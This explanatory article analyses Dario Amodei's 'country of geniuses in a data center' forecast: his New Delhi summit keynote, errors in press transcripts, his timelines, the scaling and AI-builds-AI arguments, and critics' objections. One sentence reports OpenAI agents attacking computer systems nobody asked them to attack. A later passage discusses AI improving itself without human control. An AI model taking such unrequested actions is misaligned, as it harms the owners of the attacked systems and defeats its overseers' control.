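# Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" at the India AI Impact Summit

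## What Amodei said in New Delhi

"A country of geniuses in a data center" is Dario Amodei's phrase for a great many copies of one very capable artificial intelligence (AI) system, running at the same time and able to work together, which he expects within a few years. Amodei is chief executive and co-founder of Anthropic, an American company that makes the Claude AI models. On 19 February 2026 he used the phrase in a five-minute keynote at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi and said that the world was "increasingly close" to such a country.

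An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data, in Claude's case mostly text, to produce answers, computer code and other output. An AI agent is a model with a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, which takes many steps by itself to reach the goal. Models run in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized computers with the power and cooling they need. Many copies, or instances, of one model can run there at once, all with the same training but each able to work on its own task. In his recent essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei puts the number of copies in the millions and expects a model to take in information and generate actions at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Neither figure is in the speech.

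The summit was the fourth in a series of international meetings on AI, after Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul and Paris. The first meeting dealt mainly with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. India, the first host from the Global South, shifted the agenda toward using AI in farming, health care, education and government. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, counted the references to AI safety in each summit's declaration and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, six at Paris and none at New Delhi. Ninety-two countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Singh and colleagues put attendance at about 600,000, while Jett and Perlo (2026), in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, reported more than 250,000 registrations, along with long lines and overcrowding.

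### The keynote

According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei thanked Prime Minister Narendra Modi, praised the energy of the Indian developers he had met that week, and called the technical advances since Bletchley "absolutely staggering". He said his fundamental view was that AI had been "on an exponential" for ten years, and he described the trend as "a sort of Moore's law for intelligence".

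Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at a regular interval, and the chip industry kept up a similar pace for decades. Unlike chip components, intelligence has no agreed unit, and Amodei named neither a measure nor a doubling time, so his comparison conveys little more than the shape of a curve. He said the world is "well advanced" on that curve, with only "a small number of years" to go before models surpass "the cognitive capabilities of most humans for most things", but he did not name a specific year.

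Amodei then used the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" and defined it as a group of AI agents "more capable than most humans at most things". He added that these agents would be able to "coordinate at superhuman speed".

The first half of this definition sets a lower bar than the phrase "country of geniuses" does, since few people would call someone a genius for outdoing most people at most things. (Amodei's essays set a higher bar, with a list of six properties.) The second half requires the agents to coordinate quickly, which means dividing up a job, passing results to one another and settling conflicts faster than a human organization could. Even if each model thinks 50 times faster than a person, the group can still lose most of its time to waiting and misunderstanding. Amodei asserted the coordination in half a sentence and offered no example of it.

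This level of capability, he continued, is "something the world has never seen before", and it brings both opportunities and concerns. Among the opportunities, he described a "potential" to cure diseases that have gone uncured for millennia, make people everywhere much healthier and "lift billions out of poverty". He presented these as possibilities and gave no dates, specific diseases or mechanisms, although his essays contain far more specific forecasts about medicine and economic growth. Near the end of the speech he made a firmer prediction about the economy. "We believe that AI will greatly grow the economic pie", he said, including in India and the Global South. This prediction concerns total output, which can rise a great deal without benefiting the poorest people.

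Amodei listed three risks: the autonomous behavior of AI models, their misuse by individuals and governments, and economic displacement, meaning the loss of jobs and businesses to AI. He gave the first two only one more sentence, offering to work with India on testing models for safety and security. He spent most of the rest of his remarks on economic displacement. He said AI is developing so fast that it "may lead to a time of disruption", which companies and governments will have to manage together.

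Amodei said India has "an absolutely central role" on both sides. He thinks it is suited to lead on the security and economic risks because it is the world's largest democracy. He also said that technology India pioneers has tended to set a standard for the Global South. He gave no example, but Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the Indian technology company Infosys, gave one in a conversation with him later that morning, which Digital Watch also transcribed (*Fireside Conversation*, 2026). Nilekani led the creation of Aadhaar, the digital identity system that covers about 1.4 billion Indians. He said that some version of India's public digital systems now runs in about 40 countries.

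In the conversation with Nilekani, the moderator, Rahul Matthan, asked why Amodei expected society to change slowly if the country of geniuses was so near. Amodei described a "duality" between what the technology can do and the time it takes to spread, a qualification missing from his keynote. He said that even if models stopped improving that day, their economic impact could still grow much larger, because businesses are slow to adopt new tools, and slower still in the developing world. On medicine, he pointed to AI's success in predicting the shapes of proteins and said the world needs "50 improvements like that". He also wondered aloud whether India's economy could grow 20 or 25 percent a year, though he granted that the number "sounds absurd".

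### What he announced

About half of the speech concerned Anthropic's plans in India. Anthropic had opened an office in Bengaluru that week, its second in Asia after Tokyo, led by Irina Ghose, a former head of Microsoft India. The company has clear commercial reasons to expand in India, which is the second-largest market for Claude, with about 5.8 percent of global use according to Business Today (2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue there had doubled since October 2025. Amodei also mentioned new partnerships with large Indian companies and named Infosys.

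The nonprofit work is closer to the promises about health and poverty. According to Anthropic's announcement, Pratham, a large education charity, was testing a Claude-based exam practice tool with 1,500 students in 20 schools and planned to reach 100 schools by the end of 2026. It had also adapted the tool for more than 5,000 learners in a program for women who had dropped out of school. Central Square Foundation, another education nonprofit, was to help Anthropic support developers of AI tutors and teacher coaching. With the EkStep Foundation, which builds public digital infrastructure, Anthropic was working toward a service that would give farmers expert advice. Farming employs nearly half of India's workers but makes up less than a sixth of the economy, so better advice could help many poor households. In health, Anthropic described its support for two nonprofits, one that coaches families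 in caregiving and one that connects remote patients with doctors.

These are sensible, early-stage projects that bear on whether existing models can reach people whom technology companies usually serve late or never. None of them requires a country of geniuses or is meant to cure an ancient disease.

Claude, like other models, works better in English than in Indian languages, and Anthropic had spent six months gathering better training data in ten of them, including Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Urdu. Amodei announced that Karya, an Indian organization that collects language data, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in AI, would help build tests of Claude's performance in regional languages. The tests cover practical tasks in fields such as farming and law, and Anthropic intends to let others use them.

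Amodei also said that Anthropic would join the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary commitments signed by thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and the Indian developer Sarvam AI. Under the first, companies publish anonymized statistics on how people use their systems. Its purpose, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, is to "generate evidence that supports policymaking" on jobs, skills and productivity. Under the second, companies strengthen their testing across languages and cultures, which the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called "especially important for the Global South" in Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026). Anthropic already published the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people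 use Claude at work, and its language tests were already under way. Neither commitment deals with autonomous behavior or misuse, the first two risks on Amodei's list.

### The transcripts and the press

Speech-recognition software produced the public transcripts of the keynote and misspelled some Indian names. The correct spellings below are Anthropic's. Besides the Digital Watch version, there are transcripts of two broadcasters' videos, CNBC-TV18's *We Have Spent 3 Decades Building Business In India* (2026) and ET Digital's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

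| Correct name | Digital Watch | CNBC-TV18 | ET Digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irina Ghose | Irina Ghos | Ireina Gos | Ireina Gos |
| EkStep | Extep | Xstep | Xstep |
| Pratham | Pratham | "Promethe" (run together with Central Square) | Prome |
| Karya | CARIA | Karia | Karia |
| Claude's | CLODS | Claude's | Claude's |

CNBC-TV18's title contains a larger mistake, attributing three decades of building business in India to Anthropic. Amodei was talking about Ghose's career. The pages with the two broadcasters' transcripts are also dated 18 and 14 February, both before the speech.

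The three transcripts agree on the most important sentences, though. All of them give the "country of geniuses" sentence with the same definition and with "coordinate" as the verb, and Business Today quotes it in the same words, so readers can rely on that wording.

The clearest error in the reporting is in The American Bazaar (2026), which reported Amodei as saying that such a development was "not unprecedented", when he had said the opposite. This was probably a slip in paraphrasing "never seen before", since the rest of the article follows the speech closely.

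An entry in an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, is more misleading because it looks authoritative. *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities* attributes to Amodei an estimate of a 10–25 percent chance that AI causes catastrophic harm without proper regulation. Neither that estimate nor the words "existential" and "mass unemployment", which the entry uses to describe his warning, appear in any of the three transcripts. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and says it is not an official view, but a reader who saw the figure elsewhere would not know that.

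Smaller changes in wording also shifted the meaning. Amodei compared AI with "most humans", but Business Today, outside its quotations, wrote of systems that outperform "humans across most tasks", and the OECD entry has AI surpassing human abilities in general. Rediff's *Anthropic CEO Highlights India's Key Role in AI Governance* (2026) moved the words "for most things" from the end of one sentence to the start of the next, so that Amodei seems to say that the country of geniuses is close only "for most things". Outlook Business' *India Has Central Role to Play Amid Challenges Around AI's Potential Misuse* (2026) printed the same text and mistake. AI Spectrum India's *Dario Amodei at AI India Impact Summit 2026* (2026) described "coordinated AI agents operating at superhuman speed and scale", applying the speed to everything the agents do, whereas Amodei had applied it to their coordination.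 The paraphrase is close to what he has written in his essays about the speed of individual copies, but it omits the speech's only claim about groups of agents.

A photograph got at least as much attention as Amodei's argument. When Modi and the technology executives joined hands on stage, Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did not hold each other's hands, though each held the hand of the person on his other side. Amodei had once been OpenAI's vice president of research. Asked about the moment in a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, he called the summit "extremely disorganized" (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls India's AI Summit 'disorganized'*).

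### How Pichai and Altman described AI

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, spoke directly after Amodei and made no forecast about when AI would overtake people. In his prepared text, *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, Pichai (2026) called AI "the biggest platform shift of our lifetimes", meaning a shift in the technology on which other people build, and said the world was on the cusp of "hyperprogress". He discussed data centers as physical infrastructure, such as the hub that Google is building in the coastal city of Visakhapatnam as part of a $15 billion investment in India. His examples were of people using AI as a tool: more than three million researchers working with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and millions of Indian farmers receiving AI-based monsoon forecasts. Pichai also said that the benefits for poorer countries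 were "neither guaranteed nor automatic". Amodei's word "potential" was compatible with this view, but he did not state it explicitly.

Altman's prediction was much closer to Amodei's but went further. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said that early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 data centers could hold more of the world's "intellectual capacity" than exists outside them. Outlook Business' *By 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could reside in data* reported the remark in nearly the same words. This would put machines ahead of all human minds combined, whereas Amodei's image adds one country of geniuses to the world. The date makes it easier to hold Altman to his prediction, although he did not say how to measure intellectual capacity. He also told the audience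 that "of course we could be wrong".

Altman also said more than Amodei about control of AI. He warned that centralizing the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin", and suggested that the world may need an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations-linked body that inspects nuclear programs. A country of geniuses in a data center would have an owner, and a government would probably have power over that owner. In his keynote, Amodei mentioned misuse by governments but did not discuss who should control the data center.

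## Amodei's case that such AI is near

Amodei did not have time to argue for his forecast in his five-minute keynote, but he gives his reasons in his essays and in a long podcast interview from the same month. He thinks that AI models have improved along a steady curve for more than a decade, that this curve will take them past the best human experts within a few years, and that the models have begun to speed up the work of building their successors. He expresses more doubt about these claims in the essays and interview than he did in New Delhi.

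### What counts as powerful AI

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do, Amodei uses the term "powerful AI". He dislikes the more common "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he finds imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage. Most of the essay concerns the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so he gives a six-part definition to make clear when that period begins. He expects a system that meets the definition to resemble today's large language models, though it might have a different design or consist of several models working together.

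The first requirement is intelligence. The model would have to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. No human fits this description, since a Nobel laureate in chemistry is usually an amateur at fiction and software.

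The model also has every interface a remote worker has: text, sound, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials, direct an experiment or give people instructions, and it does these things more skillfully than the most capable humans. A model that could prove a new theorem would not meet this requirement if it were worse than a good office manager at getting a delivery through customs.

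The AI Amodei describes can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finish them by itself, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design new ones. Amodei's medical hopes depend on these abilities. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that runs a research program from start to finish, and he complains that people keep mistaking this for software that analyzes other people's data.

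The last two parts of Amodei's list are the reason he describes a country rather than a single genius. Training a model takes far more computers than running one copy of it, so the same machines can afterward run millions of copies. Each copy works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow software or the physical world may limit it. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs. Amodei summarized the whole list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter."

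Amodei thought such a system would still face limits that more intelligence would not quickly remove, including laws and the speed of experiments. He rejected the idea that the world would change within days.

### The country's population

The range of 10 to 100 times human speed comes from a footnote about the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Both speeds fall within that range for a 500-word page. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes, 60 times as long as the model, and someone who types 40 words a minute needs twelve and a half minutes, about 37 times as long. Larger models tend to run more slowly and better chips make them faster, but Amodei wrote that the two effects had roughly canceled out.

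However, reading and typing speeds are a poor guide to how long a model takes to solve a hard problem. It may have to write hundreds of pages of reasoning, or try 40 approaches, to find an answer that an expert sees at once. A copy that works 40 times faster than a person but needs 40 attempts where the person needs one has no advantage in speed.

A rough calculation, which is not Amodei's, gives a sense of the numbers. Take one million copies at ten times human speed, the low end of his range, and let them run all 168 hours of the week against a person's 40:

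1,000,000 × 10 × (168 ÷ 40) = 42,000,000

So they would do as much thinking as about 42 million full-time workers. At 100 times human speed, that rises to 420 million, and every additional million copies adds the same amount. This calculation measures hours of thought rather than results. It also leaves out that copies of one model have the same training and may well make the same mistakes, unlike 42 million separate people.

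In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of "say, 50 million people" appearing around 2027, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. That is close to 42 million, and he may have done a similar calculation. But he then supposed that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster" than humans, more than the 10 to 100 times in the definition he repeats in the same essay. If that speed comes on top of the 50 million, then the 50 million are copies, and at just 100 times human speed they would do the thinking of 21 billion full-time workers, more than twice the world's population.

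The figure of 50 million comes from a thought experiment about how a national security adviser should react to such a country, and the word "say" suggests that it is not an estimate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, reported the figure for Fortune under a headline that credited every AI cluster with the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

### The forecast from 2024 to 2026

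In one sentence of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He then set the question aside.

Four months later, in February 2025, Anthropic gave firmer dates in a statement on the Paris summit, saying that powerful AI would arrive possibly in 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". In January 2026 Amodei repeated his six-part definition word for word and wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further out. Quartz counted 12 uses of "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that essay. Coverage of his forecast tended to omit the possibility of a longer wait. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei had a "strong belief" that the world would face the country of geniuses within a year or two.

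Amodei gave his most exact numbers in *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90 percent. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. He split the remaining 10 percent evenly between upheavals, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories, and a doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check. Later in the interview he gave the ten-year figure as "99%, 95%", so the exact numbers do not deserve much weight.

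In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the trends behind AI progress continue for "only a year or two longer".

| Date | Where | Description | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Six-part definition, including intelligence above a Nobel Prize winner's in most fields | As early as 2026, possibly much later |
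| February 2025 | Anthropic, statement on the Paris summit | Like "an entirely new state populated by highly intelligent people" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | The same six-part definition, plus the 50 million people | Perhaps 1–2 years away, perhaps considerably further out |
| February 2026 | Patel, interview | "Country of geniuses in a data center", with the 2024 essay as its source | About 50/50 within one to three years, 90 percent within ten |
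| 19 February 2026 | Digital Watch, New Delhi transcript | Agents "more capable than most humans at most things" that coordinate at superhuman speed | "Increasingly close", a "small number of years" |
| June 2026 | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | "Powerful AI", or the country of geniuses | Likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two |

Amodei did not use the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" at the start of either of his two essays of autumn 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote instead of a "swarm" of agents, after a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that AI is passing human abilities "in domain after domain", which sounds more like a description of the present than a forecast.

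In October 2024, Amodei's earliest date for the country of geniuses was 2026. By June 2026 it was the middle of 2027, only a few months closer after twenty months. "As early as 2026" gave the start of a range, with no probability attached, so it would be unfair to call the prediction a failure. Amodei told Patel that his hunch had been 2026 or perhaps 2027, and that he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two. The real test of his forecasts will come between 2027 and 2030.

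The latest date for such AI has also moved back, which is harder to explain away. If Amodei is 90 percent sure of it by early 2036, he can be at most 90 percent sure of it by 2030, which is rather low for "almost certainly". Either Anthropic's statement was too strong or Amodei became more careful when Patel asked him for a number.

Patel also asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if its chief executive believed all this. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to around $10 billion at the start of 2026, and on that trend it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But computing capacity takes a year or two to arrange, and Amodei said that buying enough for that much revenue could bankrupt the company if revenue grew only fivefold a year. He said he was much less unsure about the technology than about how quickly customers would pay for it.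 His position is coherent, but it makes Anthropic's spending plans weak evidence of how firmly he believes in the early dates.

### Nobel laureates and most humans

In his essays, Amodei holds such AI to a Nobel standard, but in his New Delhi speech he compares it with "most humans". Nearly the whole range of human expertise lies between these two standards. Most people cannot program, read an X-ray or draft a contract, so a model that does these things moderately well is already better at them than most humans, though it may be worse than any competent programmer, radiologist or lawyer.

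If, in 2028, AI models do most office tasks better than a typical person but cannot run a research program without expert help, Amodei will have been right by the speech's definition, or at least the part about ability, but wrong or early by the essays' definition. He and his critics could then quote him accurately in support of opposite conclusions. Each forecast is best judged by the definition that came with it. The dates of 2026 and 2027 and the 90 percent belong with the Nobel standard, since Amodei referred Patel to *Machines of Loving Grace* for the description. Only the "small number of years" in New Delhi belongs with the lower standard.

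The choice also affects the speech's promises. Amodei measures his timeline for medical progress from the point when a system meets the six-part definition. The world already has several billion people about as capable as most humans, so it is not obvious that another 42 million at that level would cure an ancient disease.

The definition in the speech requires the copies to coordinate faster than people do, while the essays only require them to collaborate "in the same way humans would".

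Amodei probably simplified for a general audience, and he returned to "Powerful AI" in June. He has also suggested a test that does not depend on wording. If the country of geniuses existed, he told Patel, "we would know it", and so would everyone in Washington. He added that it very clearly did not exist in February 2026. This test guards against claims that the country exists on a technicality, but it does not help in judging how near it is.

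Patel asked about a more concrete case. His video editors get better over months as they learn his tastes and his audience's, and he asked when he would have no reason to prefer an editor with six months on the job to an AI with the same experience. Amodei answered that the country of geniuses could do that work. It would use a computer as a person does, study earlier episodes and the reactions to them online, and ask Patel and his staff questions. He estimated that this was one to three years away. Editing a podcast well has little to do with Nobel Prizes or average ability, and anyone who employs an editor could check the result.

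### The scaling argument

The main reason Amodei gives for expecting powerful AI soon is the scaling laws. Researchers trained models with different amounts of computing power and data, and found that errors fell by a predictable amount as these increased. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document this pattern, and in the January essay he extended it to essentially every measurable cognitive skill. He thinks AI has improved smoothly, even though public opinion swings every few months between believing that it has hit a wall and believing that some breakthrough has changed everything.

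He has held a version of this view since 2017, when he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told Patel that it argued clever new methods matter much less than a few ingredients: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a goal that training can keep pursuing at any scale, and some mathematical adjustments that keep the process stable. When he first saw scaling succeed, in 2019, he gave it about even odds of leading to such AI.

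For years, companies trained models to predict the next piece of text, a stage known as pre-training. They now add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. According to Amodei, the same pattern has appeared there, with results on mathematics contests rising "log-linearly" with the length of training. Each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. If ten times the training takes a score from 40 to 60 percent, reaching 80 percent takes a hundred times the original amount. To sustain steady gains, companies have to keep multiplying their chips, their spending or the efficiency of their methods, so the exponential Amodei talks about is partly exponential growth in what goes into the models.

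His argument has the advantage of a modest first assumption, that a trend more than ten years old will last another year or two, and he grants that even this is "not certain". But the trend could continue without models reaching the level of a Nobel laureate in that time, so he also needs the separate claim that they will. He supports it with a looser comparison, in which models have advanced from a smart high school student to a smart college student to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work, with programming further ahead. Those steps are not equal on any agreed scale, and he calls the front edge of progress "a little bit uneven".

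Lockwood, a specialist in supercomputers, made a related complaint in his notes on the January essay. He thinks Amodei has reinterpreted the scaling laws so that they are jagged up close and smooth from a distance, much as people have kept reinterpreting Moore's law so that it still holds. The complaint has some merit, because the original laws related computing power to a measured error, and anyone with enough computers could check them. A smooth rise in "cognitive capabilities" is much harder to refute until someone chooses a measure. Amodei did cite one, an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person about four hours.

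Patel asked why companies would pay for custom practice environments to teach models Slack, spreadsheets and web browsers if models were close to learning as people do. Amodei replied that the environments are meant to produce general ability. GPT-1, an early language model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. Its successor learned from a broad sample of the internet, and its skills began to carry over to tasks it had never seen. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as the range of tasks widens.

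He conceded that it is a "genuine puzzle" why models need trillions of words while people manage with far fewer. He guessed that this does not matter, because training does part of what evolution did for the human brain, and because a trained model can learn a good deal from material it is given. A model can take in a million words at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read. In February 2026, models still could not learn things and retain them as an employee does. Amodei saw a good chance of solving this within a year or two and thought the country of geniuses might not need lasting learning.

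Amodei's record of predicting what models can do counts somewhat in his favor, though a correct prediction can still give people the wrong idea of what will follow. In 2023 he told Patel that within three years it would be hard to tell an AI system from a generally well-educated person after an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in 2026 that this had come true, but said he had expected such a system to automate large parts of office work, and it had not.

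The doubt Amodei takes most seriously concerns tasks without a clear right answer. A computer can check whether a program runs, and training can reward the model accordingly. Nobody can quickly check a plan for a mission to Mars, a novel, or a scientific discovery on the scale of CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. Amodei says that skill already carries over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, and he gives this worry only about a 5 percent chance of being right. That seems low, given that his own definition of powerful AI includes writing very good novels and that he expects discoveries like CRISPR to drive medical progress. A system that could do everything except these would be extremely valuable, but it would not be the "country of geniuses" he described.

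### AI that helps to build AI

Amodei's other reason is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. If models write the software engineers use to build the next models, each generation can arrive sooner than the last. In the January essay, in a passage Lockwood quotes, he wrote that this loop was gaining speed every month and might be only one to two years from the point where the current generation of AI builds the next one by itself.

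In a footnote to his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that AI would probably be used to make more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. By September 2026 he gave this effect much more weight, writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, chiefly because of its growing ability to build the next generation.

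The share of code written by AI is the figure people usually cite for the loop, but it is a poor measure of it. Axios reported in January that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming behind Anthropic's products. Amodei told Patel that the share of lines written by AI is "a very weak criterion". Even if AI writes all of a company's code, the company can still need people for much of the rest of a software engineer's work, such as setting up computers, testing features and writing memos. Amodei estimated that in February 2026 coding models made the whole process perhaps 15 to 20 percent faster, up from about 5 percent six months earlier.

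A rule called Amdahl's law, which he mentioned in the interview, explains how so much AI-written code can produce so modest a gain. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose, for illustration, that programming is 30 percent of the work of developing a model and AI doubles its speed. Development as a whole would then go about 18 percent faster. If AI made programming instantaneous, the gain would be only about 43 percent, because choosing experiments, waiting for training runs and interpreting the results would take as long as before. The loop becomes powerful only when AI takes over those parts too.

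Patel doubted that the gains were real. He cited a study from the previous year in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20 percent less productive. He also asked why the leading companies keep overtaking one another if a better coding model gives its owner such an advantage. Amodei answered that an advantage of 5 percent had been too small to notice, that it was now growing, and that competitors also used Anthropic's models. As for the study, he said the improvement inside Anthropic was "really unambiguous" and that the company could see it in each new model it launched.

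This was thin evidence because it came from the head of the company that sells the tools and did not separate the effect of AI from that of more money and chips. Later evidence is better for him. By November 2026 Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). New staff and computers may account for part of that doubling, so it is not directly comparable with his 15 to 20 percent, but it fits his picture of a snowball better than it fits Patel's doubts.

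Amodei now wants to restrain this process. In September he called on companies to improve their models more slowly, hoping to gain perhaps an extra year or two for safety work. In November he proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves itself without people in control. If governments and companies did as he asks, powerful AI would arrive later than the trends imply, so its absence in 2028 would not by itself show that he had misjudged the technology.

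## The case that AI systems are not geniuses

Amodei's forecast assumes that a model that keeps getting better at hard problems will eventually do what geniuses do. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which distributes open AI models, argued in his early 2025 blog post *The Einstein AI model* that this misunderstands genius. He predicted that current methods would lead to "a country of yes-men on servers".

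### The straight-A student

Wolf draws on his own career. He was always near the top of his class because he could tell where a professor was heading and guess the exam questions. But when he began a doctorate, he judged himself a mediocre researcher. He could invent only minor variations on what was already in books, and he found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He concluded that Einstein was not simply a top student with better grades.

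Wolf sees AI models as the same kind of student he was. Developers train them to be helpful assistants and measure their progress with exams such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, whose questions are very hard but have known answers. Wolf thinks a breakthrough starts with a question nobody has asked or a suspicion that the textbooks are wrong. Copernicus had to go against everything in what Wolf calls his "training dataset" to propose that the Earth circles the Sun.

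Wolf agrees with Amodei that a few discoveries, perhaps one or two a year, account for most scientific progress. If models cannot make those discoveries, they could do everything else a scientist does and still not bring about the "compressed 21st century", Amodei's term for 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress in 5 to 10 years.

The biographical part of the argument is weak. Marie Curie came first in her physics degree and won two Nobel Prizes. Wolf's main modern example, CRISPR, also supports his argument less than he thinks. Researchers first noticed CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences in 1987 and did not show until 2007 that they serve as an immune defense. Wolf writes that biologists had regarded CRISPR as a bacterial immune system since the 1980s, and that Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier thought of using it to edit genes 25 years later. They published five years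 after the 2007 finding, once they had worked out how one of the system's enzymes finds and cuts DNA. Their breakthrough owed at least as much to solving a well-defined problem as to questioning accepted ideas.

Wolf's argument about exams is stronger. A test made up of questions with known answers can't show whether a model would think of a good new question, however high the model scores. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, reports that it scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, one of the two exams Wolf named. On the other, Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65 percent. The near-perfect score on FrontierMath doesn't weaken Wolf's argument.

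In a postscript, Wolf predicted that AI would soon produce at least one mathematical proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said this would not be a breakthrough of Einstein's kind. He said the same of "move 37", which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. He considered the move a good student's answer to a question posed by the rules of Go, whereas an Einstein might have invented the game. Fortune (2025) later reported him making the same comparison. In mathematics, he wrote, the equivalent of inventing Go would be to open a new area of research by connecting fields that nobody had connected before.

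Wolf set this standard more than a year before the results that now test it, so he did not raise it in response to them. An opponent could still object that the postscript makes his position very hard to refute.

### The charge of promotion

A blunter objection is that Amodei has something to sell. Kate Aronoff makes it in The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God*, published in June 2026, two days after Amodei's essay on AI policy. Anthropic was then preparing to go public and approaching a valuation of $1 trillion. Aronoff called the benefits Amodei promises "ill-defined" and presented him as an ordinary chief executive who wants to write the rules for his own company. On this view, the promises and the warnings that AI could threaten humanity both help sell the product by making it sound enormously powerful.

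Aronoff was writing about Amodei's policy proposals, but the argument applies just as well to the "country of geniuses", a flattering description of something Anthropic hopes to sell.

Amodei anticipated this problem in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he said he had seldom written about the benefits of AI partly because companies that do so "can come off like propagandists". He also thought it dangerous to see technological goals "in essentially religious terms", which is close to Aronoff's complaint about him. Sixteen months later he used his "country of geniuses" phrase in a keynote in which he also announced a new office and business partnerships.

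"Ill-defined" fairly describes the benefits in the New Delhi speech, though not those in the 2024 essay. Amodei's motive to sell the models is a good reason not to take his word for how capable they are, but it does not show that he is wrong. The best evidence of their capability does not depend on trusting the seller, and a good deal of it appeared in 2026.

### Two open problems

Some of the strongest evidence for originality comes from mathematics, where researchers can write a proof in a language called Lean and have a computer check every step. A proof that passes is correct regardless of who produced it or what they hoped to gain.

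In October 2026, AI models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them.

Cook (2026) gives a short account for non-specialists in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(*δn*) steps for some fixed *δ* above zero, so each extra variable multiplies the work by a constant factor. The new method needs only 2^(*o*(*n*)) steps, where *o*(*n*) is a quantity that becomes negligible compared with *n* as *n* grows.

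According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. In the process, it wrote 14 million tokens (fragments of words), enough to fill about 21,000 pages. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and a Lean version exists. An OpenAI model independently reached a similar result at about the same time. The text of Anthropic's paper is labelled as mainly AI-generated, and the extent of human understanding is given as "some parts".

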